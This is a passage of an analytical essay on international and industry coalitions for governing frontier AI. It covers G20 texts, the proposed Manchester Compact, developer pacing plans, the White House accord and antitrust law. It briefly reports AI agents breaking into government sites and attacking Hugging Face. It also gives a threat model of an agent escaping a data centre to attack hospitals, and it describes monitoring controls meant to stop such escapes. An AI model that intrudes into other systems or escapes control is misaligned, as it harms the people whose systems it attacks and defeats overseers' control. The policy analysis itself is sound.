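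A working channel between Washington and Beijing could still be valuable. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network, Washington could use the channel to quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. Similar incidents have already happened elsewhere. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* mentions OpenAI agents that got into an Australian government portal and several US government sites.

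However, a government that sent a warning would also reveal to a rival what its models can do and how poorly their developers control them. It might prefer to keep quiet and hope that nobody traced the attack. As long as the two sides have not defined a reportable incident, it could do so without breaking a promise.

### The G20 and the proposed Manchester Compact

The G20, which includes the United States, China and most of their main partners, has already agreed on a text about AI this year, but one that recommends less regulation. G20 ministers unanimously endorsed the Carolina Principles, a US proposal, a few weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. The principles favour rules for particular sectors over general ones, advise against new regulatory bodies for AI, and recommend that governments consider the drawbacks of delaying new products. Eastland reported in *US secures G20 support for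 light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that the principles are not binding and that G20 leaders would consider adopting them in December.

The wording helps explain how such different governments could agree. According to El Universal's *EU propone al G20 marco para impulsar la IA*, the ministers' declaration merely allows for sector-based and risk-based approaches, where appropriate and in line with national circumstances, and preserves each state's sovereignty over how it governs AI. The European Union could sign without repealing any of its AI rules, and China without loosening its own.

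The absence of the likeliest objector also made consensus easier at the G20 in two consecutive years, but the resulting texts lacked that country's consent. The United States did not invite South Africa to any G20 meeting during the US presidency of the group, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20*. A year earlier, the United States had itself stayed away from the G20 summit in Johannesburg. The leaders who attended adopted a declaration calling for AI that serves development and for help to countries with little capacity of their own, according to Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

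G20 foreign ministers met in Atlanta at the end of October and could not agree on a joint statement, so the United States issued one alone. The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus* quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who blamed the presence of countries at war with one another. The group's membership had hardly changed since the Carolina Principles, but the subject was different, and so was what members would have to concede to reach agreement.

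G20 leaders will meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN in September that he wanted to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards on frontier AI. Hours earlier, Trump had repeated his view that concerns about AI are a "hoax" (The Journal, *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety*, 2026).

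Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants G20 leaders to adopt a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes its four safeguards:

- humans stay in control of AI systems and can intervene;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents;
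- independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks;
- the public benefits, for example through science and medicine.

Burnham supported the plan with a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute warned that AI capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until the Manchester summit to act.

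The institute planned to publish proposed technical standards before the Miami meeting. Testers in several countries could then start using them before the leaders agreed on anything.

The G20 has 21 members, including the European Union and the African Union, and works by consensus. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles to Britain's plan for a G20 agreement. It calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", but that name would better suit an agreement among whichever states want to sign, which Britain could still seek if the G20 refuses.

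The Carolina Principles may make Burnham's task harder because opponents could cite them against any new international body, but independent assessment might be acceptable if existing institutes carry it out. Burnham points to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups drew up principles for each country to apply. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) quotes him as saying that this method "worked". But governments in 2008 were already losing money and wanted stricter rules for banks, while the most powerful member of the G20 in 2026 wants lighter rules for AI.

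### How the agreements compare

The table sets out the main agreements in order of date. Only the Council of Europe convention can bind states legally.

| Agreement | Members | Earlier cooperation | US and China both inside | Legal force | Most specific obligation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Mixed | Yes | Not binding | Study risks together and meet again | Three more summits and joint scientific reports |
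| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 states and the EU | Mixed | No, US only | Not binding | Prepare thresholds for severe risk | No thresholds in the Paris summit statement |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Ten parties on the first day | Mostly long-standing | No, US only | Binding after ratification | Assess and reduce risks to human rights | Canada and Japan signed in 2025 |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Nine states and the EU | Mostly long-standing | No, US only | Not binding | Cooperate on testing | Joint tests, then a new name |
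| Carolina Principles, 2026 | G20 without South Africa | Long, but with deep conflicts | Yes | Not binding | Avoid new AI regulators | On the agenda for Miami |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Two states | Little on AI | Yes | Not binding | Set up a channel for AI incidents | Not working in mid-November |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | Nine states and nine companies | Partly through earlier AI summits | No | Not binding | Put test results in a public directory | Open to new supporters |
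| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | Ten states | Partly through Pax Silica | No, US only | Not binding | Set up working groups | European signatures expected |

The eight agreements fit the claim poorly, though they are too few and share too many members for statistical analysis, and they cover different subjects. The ten partners in San Francisco had cooperated before but agreed on nothing that would restrain a frontier developer. Two rivals with little experience of working together on AI agreed to warn each other about incidents, which is a more specific measure against the dangers of frontier AI. This doesn't show that rivals bargain better, because neither group has carried out its promise yet and a warning system doesn't restrain anyone either.

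The San Francisco group might have been able to agree on limits, but it never tried. Its leading member opposes them, and the members' shared aim was to protect a technology and spread its use. Cohesion helps a coalition pursue its members' aims, so it leads to strict rules only if the members want them.

Leaving out a reluctant party has not been enough either. The Seoul ministers promised more without China than the Bletchley signatories had promised with it, but they had no staff or procedure for turning the promise into thresholds. The institutes' network had both and has carried out joint tests. Those tests are the best evidence here that earlier cooperation helps, though only for technical work that requires little sacrifice from any government or company.

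The European Union's AI Act is the strongest example of cohesion, though it is a law rather than an agreement between governments. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. These duties apply to any developer that offers such a model in the Union, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

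The European Union's 27 members were a large group and did not all agree, but they had decades of practice in making law together. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties for frontier AI models in late 2023, but none of them could have blocked the law alone, because it needed only a qualified majority. The voting rule and the institutions to enforce the result therefore probably mattered more than the number of states.

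### A coalition without the two leading powers

If the United States rejects global rules and its talks with China stay vague, other states could go ahead without them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin School, argues that "bridge powers", advanced economies that can't keep up with either country on their own, might build advanced AI together. Four or five of them could pool their chips, researchers and data instead of each paying for a model that is out of date on release.

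The coalition could reserve the shared model for states that follow its rules on testing and security. Access would be a large benefit only if the model were good. If it lagged well behind American models, companies in the member states would keep buying the American ones, and membership would be a burden.

The blueprint is also a plan to build frontier AI rather than restrain it, so a successful project would add another developer to the race. The project could make the race safer if its members published their safety methods and slowed down when tests went badly, or more dangerous if they cut corners to catch up. The founding states would have to choose between these approaches before spending billions on data centres, because pressure to show results would grow afterwards.

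Leicht's objection that middle powers lack leverage is weakest for states that supply essential parts of the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But Japan and South Korea have signed the US-led San Francisco Declaration, and the Netherlands was expected to follow. If a coalition of middle powers asked these states to withhold equipment from American companies, complying would mean turning against the partner that organises their supply chain security. Washington could also make each of them a separate offer.

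Access to their markets gives them more usable leverage, but only for modest demands. Suppose an American developer earns 25% of its revenue in the coalition's countries. To keep those customers, it would accept independent tests that cost 2% of its revenue, but not a limit on training that it expected to cost 40%. A coalition of middle powers could therefore obtain testing and incident reports from the leading developers, but probably not a halt.

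Others question the legitimacy of any coalition that picks its members. The Toda Peace Institute's essay makes this criticism of Dario Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies, and China opposes exclusive groupings in AI. Limiting a coalition to democracies would also exclude potentially useful members such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, monarchies that belong to Pax Silica. The coalition could respond by admitting any state that accepts the same inspections. It could also argue that a deal between Washington and Beijing would be even less inclusive, since two governments would decide for everyone. Both responses would be more convincing if the coalition also offered poorer countries something they have asked for, such as the help with technical capacity in the Johannesburg declaration.

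The hardest objection to answer is that a coalition that hosts little frontier development removes little of the risk by stopping its own. Rules on market access extend further, because they apply to foreign companies that want to sell in the coalition's markets. But developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and some they never release. An AI agent that escapes from a data centre in Texas during training can attack a hospital in Toronto or Berlin, even if the model was never for sale there. To address that danger, the coalition would need access to the developer's own tests, which it would have to persuade either the company or the US government to grant.

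## What coalitions of AI developers have agreed

Only a developer can show outsiders how a model behaves before its release, so states that want rules for frontier AI depend partly on what the companies will accept. The companies have also made promises of their own, but they have promised one another very little. They seem well placed to make such promises, because four American companies lead the field and the heads of three of them once worked together. Sam Altman and Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, and Dario Amodei led research there before leaving to start Anthropic, but they parted as rivals.

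### How firms differ from states

A developer that holds back can lose customers within weeks once a rival releases a better model, and its engineers and investors can leave almost as quickly. A state that restrains its industry usually has years before the disadvantage becomes obvious.

Unlike sovereign states, American AI developers are all subject to one government. Congress could impose one rule on every developer in the country and have an agency enforce it. The companies can therefore either agree among themselves or ask for a law, although neither would bind their Chinese competitors.

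Competition law also treats AI developers differently from states. States can agree to hold back a technology, but developers that do so risk a lawsuit, because a court may see their pact to slow down as a cartel.

The kind of step a company has taken therefore matters. Companies may make parallel statements in favour of the same policy while each stays free to do as it likes. A company takes unilateral action when it changes its own conduct whatever its rivals do. Under a mutual commitment, companies make promises to one another, so each can complain if another breaks its promise. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September called for a mutual commitment on pace, in which all frontier developers would jointly negotiate a pacing framework and let third parties verify it.

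### Early promises

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 the members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers only this sharing and doesn't restrict what each company builds.

In the month the forum was founded, the Biden administration published voluntary commitments on testing models, sharing information and detecting AI-generated content. Sixteen companies eventually signed. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all of them whether they would keep the commitments, and only some said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Google and Salesforce had reported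 progress, but FedScoop notes that the companies might have done the same work without the commitments.

Companies made more demanding promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen developers, later twenty, agreed to publish policies stating which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below that level of risk. The policies were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy that year, so roughly three in five signatories kept the commitment that is easiest to check.

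Many of these policies were vague. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended this as a way to learn quickly. He compared the policies to an early version of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves. He argued that rigorous standards could take decades to develop, so critics should ask how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions.

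A company that can easily strengthen its own policy can also easily weaken it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the rewritten policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A party in the participation game reasons this way when it expects the others to carry on. The original pledge was deep and specific, but Anthropic abandoned it after deciding that keeping it unilaterally would put the company at too great a disadvantage.

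### The call to slow down

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that AI was advancing too quickly, partly because it was speeding up its own development, and that the companies building it did not fully control it. Alberto summarises his three-stage proposal in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them. Then developers in the United States and other democracies would coordinate, and eventually there would be some coordination with China.

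The leaders of three rival companies endorsed the essay that day. The table shows what each company promised, along with the times given in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

| Company | What its leader said, and when | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei called for pacing at 10 a.m. | To admit independent evaluators |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later | Nothing |
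| OpenAI | Altman agreed on the need for pacing at 12:30 p.m. | To admit independent evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis called the direction correct at 7 p.m. | Nothing |

All four leaders supported a slower pace, but none promised to slow down. Hassabis added that the details needed to be worked out. The four could agree quickly because agreeing required little of them, much as states agree quickly on texts that require little of them.

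Even the promise about evaluators has proved hard to keep. Amodei wanted them to have the same access as employees, but according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have given them less to protect their intellectual property. The public sees even less, as Anthropic's cuts to the evidence in METR's report showed.

Governments were less welcoming than the rival companies. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's development and keep American dominance. David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or a political stunt before the midterm elections.

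### The White House accord

Seventeen days later Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the two-page text, which sets out four layers of control for each company:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking into other systems;
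- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance or how capable a model may become. The accord creates no legal duty either, although Trump called it "morally binding". Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single method of testing. Each company could therefore choose its own auditor and tests, so two companies could both pass while meeting very different standards. The findings would go to each company's own board.

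The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also quotes a passage suggesting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Trump's signature is notable because he opposes AI rules.

On 3 December, administration officials met with the companies and set dates. The table follows the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

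| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will monitor alignment and keep models from entering other systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for their internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

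The dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor. They still won't know whether the auditor found anything or whether the company acted on the findings. The "minimum standards" are also internal, so the companies could meet that deadline with six different sets of standards.

### The two plans of 30 November

Amodei published the second part of his essay on 30 November, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement a few hours later. Both propose making further progress conditional on better safeguards, but they differ on who would enforce that condition.

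Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, or how well it follows human intentions. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from building capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller research projects continued.

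Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its closest rival by three months, the delay would use up about half that lead. In the meantime, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Outsiders can't easily check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that only Anthropic knew the original start date and will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The company had already told investors in an October filing that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule did change, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Legal protections for investors thus offer weak verification, though they weren't designed for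 that.

The financial cost is also uncertain. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company went public. Tech Trenches cautions that some funds had to buy shares that day because an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes.

Amodei's proposals for federal law go further than the accord. Companies would have to assess risks before they train a model, use it internally or release it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block dangerous ones. Evaluators would work inside companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. A regulator would set capability thresholds that no developer could cross without matching improvements in safety and security.

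The remaining proposal would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build its successors, and the regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it this way, except for safety work.

If a developer finished such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep its researchers from using the newest model 12% of the time, a 60-day wait 50% and a 90-day wait 75%, though they could still use the previous model. The legal wait would slow development much more than Anthropic's own rule does. The effect of either rule depends heavily on the exception for safety work, because a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research but also make the model better at building its successor.

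OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", because people may be unable to control a system they cannot understand, even if its goals match theirs. The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. The statement builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had asked developers on 22 November to agree on such measures, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

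OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. For a text of *N* pieces, it is

perplexity = (1 / probability the model gave to the whole text)<sup>1/N</sup>

A model has a perplexity of 4 if it gives each correct piece a probability of one quarter, and 2 if it gives each a probability of one half, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time.

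According to UA.News, Pachocki acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. One reason is that models split text into pieces of different lengths. If two models predict a page equally well, but one splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 200, a perplexity of 9 for the first is equivalent to 3 for the second. The parties to an agreement could fix this by measuring prediction per character on a shared text, which they would have to keep secret so that nobody could train on it. Even then, perplexity would not measure how dangerous a model becomes when developers give it tools or more time to work on a problem. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

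| | Anthropic's plan | OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | A federal regulator | Developers, through shared standards |
| How to measure capability | Left to the regulator | Perplexity and other evaluations |
| What a developer must show | Matching improvements in safety and security | Sufficient safeguards, starting with monitoring |
| Limit on AI that builds AI | A wait of 60 to 90 days | No separate limit |
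| What happens to a violator | The regulator can block the model | Not stated |

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific about enforcement than the 2026 statement. It suggested that developers might agree to limit the growth of capabilities to a certain rate per year. A new organisation would back the agreement, and an international authority would inspect the most powerful projects. The 2026 statement gives more detail on what to measure but does not name an inspector.

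The two plans could work together, with a regulator using OpenAI's measurements to decide when Anthropic's proposed restrictions apply. But neither plan binds Chinese developers, and Amodei accepts that this limits how far American companies can slow down. If the American lead is about seven months, as Finke assumes, five six-week delays would use up nearly all of it. Amodei therefore also supports three bills meant to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which would give American developers more time.

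Some critics think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei considers a pause or ban infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

### Statements, actions and commitments

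The table sorts the main steps by what each company owed to the others.

| Step | Kind | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Separate promises to the government | What companies publish |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Separate promises under a common text | Whether a policy exists |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Mutual commitment to share information | Very little |
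| Endorsements of 12 September 2026 | Parallel statements | Nothing, since they contain no duties |
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Unilateral action that a rival matched | What the evaluators may publish |
| OpenAI's pause in September | Unilateral action | What OpenAI reports |
| White House accord | Separate promises, plus a mutual one to meet | Whether auditors and committees exist |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Unilateral action | Statements to investors |

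The Paris Declaration and the ten principles that Britain obtained in early December also belong with the separate promises under a common text.

The promises that AI developers made together required them to give up little. The steps that slowed a developer were all unilateral, and the company could reverse them without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". It had already stopped some training for two weeks in the summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

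A safety practice that one company adopts alone can still spread to others. Amodei encourages people who take a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in adopting them. This works best for practices that are easy to copy and attractive to engineers, such as publishing a safety policy. A rival is less likely to copy a long delay, because it can gain more customers by continuing.

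A company can also make its restraint conditional, as Anthropic did in June when it offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The condition protects Anthropic from free-riders, but it also lets any one rival cancel the offer. If four developers each had an 80% chance of accepting, independently of the others, the chance that all four would accept would be 41%. With six developers, it would be 26%. Even if all of them accepted, they would need a way to check that the others had slowed down, and a legal way to make the deal.

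### What competition law allows

Nine days after the endorsements, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying customers.

American law forbids companies from agreeing to restrain trade, and private parties who win such a case can recover three times their losses. But it doesn't forbid companies from behaving alike. In a 2007 case about telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs must present facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just parallel conduct.

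Four rivals endorsed the same idea within nine hours on 12 September, and slowing down makes little commercial sense unless competitors do it too. Courts can treat such facts as signs of an agreement, which would help subscribers. But publicly endorsing an essay is not a promise to follow it, and the developers kept releasing models. Anthropic launched one ten days after the essay, and Google released four that autumn. Subscribers would struggle to show a loss unless they could identify something the companies had jointly held back.

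A real agreement to slow down would be harder to defend under antitrust law. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case. AI developers would be delaying a dangerous technology rather than a safety technology, but that purpose may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, because it did not accept that competition itself was the danger.

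The law therefore discourages mutual commitments, which would best protect a cautious developer from its rivals. Parallel statements are legally safer because they commit nobody to anything. This helps explain why the companies' joint texts are so shallow, although commercial rivalry would probably have produced similar texts anyway.

AI companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes an alternative way to structure safety talks between the companies until "real leadership arrives in Washington". The suspicion has some basis, because companies that discuss when to train their next models also learn when their rivals will have new models to sell, and could use this to avoid competing.

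Existing law allows some cooperation. Companies can lobby together for a law, even one that would slow them all down. They can usually develop common safety tests, because courts weigh the benefits of a technical standard against its effects on competition. The Defense Production Act also lets companies make certain voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Trump's signature on the accord gives them no such defence, so the companies still need lawyers at their regular meetings.

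Congress could limit any exemption to safety thresholds, test results and the length of delays, and exclude prices, customers and wages. An independent body could collect each company's training plans and tell the others only whether everyone had complied. The framework requested in the New York State Assembly letter would fit this design because third parties would verify it.

Amodei's plan avoids much of the antitrust problem because it relies on a law that sets the same limits for everyone, and a company that obeys a law isn't making an agreement with its rivals. OpenAI's shared standards would not avoid the problem if the developers themselves agreed to stop at each threshold.

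### Who gains from regulation

Asking for a law exposes the companies to a different accusation, that of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its leading firms shape regulation to serve their own interests. In 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear, and in 2026 he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that only companies with "armies of lawyers" can afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants. He also asks who would watch the officials with the power to shut down a model.

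The concern about cost is reasonable. Suppose audits, evaluators and reports cost every developer $40 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $80 million. A law could exempt small companies until they trained a frontier model, but a start-up would then face the full cost just as it was trying to catch up with the leaders.

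Anthropic's lobbying gave critics another argument in October, when a draft bill it had promoted in Congress leaked. One of its lobbyists promised to revise the text, including on whether federal rules would override state laws, according to UA.News. A weak federal law that blocked stricter state laws would suit developers well. But in his November essay, Amodei called for a federal law that is "a floor rather than a ceiling". He also wrote that obeying it should not protect companies from liability for the harm they cause, a condition that a company seeking protection from lawsuits would be unlikely to want.

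Amodei's proposed waiting period would also restrict the leading developers most. The developer with the most powerful model could not use it to build the next one during the wait, while a follower whose models did not advance the frontier could keep using its own. Mandatory audits favour large companies, but the wait would help smaller ones catch up, so the charge of regulatory capture is stronger against the audits than against the wait.

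In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replies to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. UA.News reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the accusation of regulatory capture, arguing that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry. His argument is less reassuring about what happens later, because few people will follow the meetings at which an agency decides how to measure a capability threshold, and the companies will send experts to all of them.

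The strongest objection to voluntary restraint is that it fails unless it binds everyone. OpenAI writes that it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because keeping it could have left the company behind its competitors. Amodei concludes that only a law can secure wide compliance and that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

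This reply supports a common rule but doesn't settle who should write it. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says the government should be able to block or deter dangerous releases but should not have overly broad powers. Congress could accept both points and still have people with no stake in a developer draft the rule. It could also require the regulator to publish the evidence for each threshold, so that smaller companies and outside researchers could challenge it.
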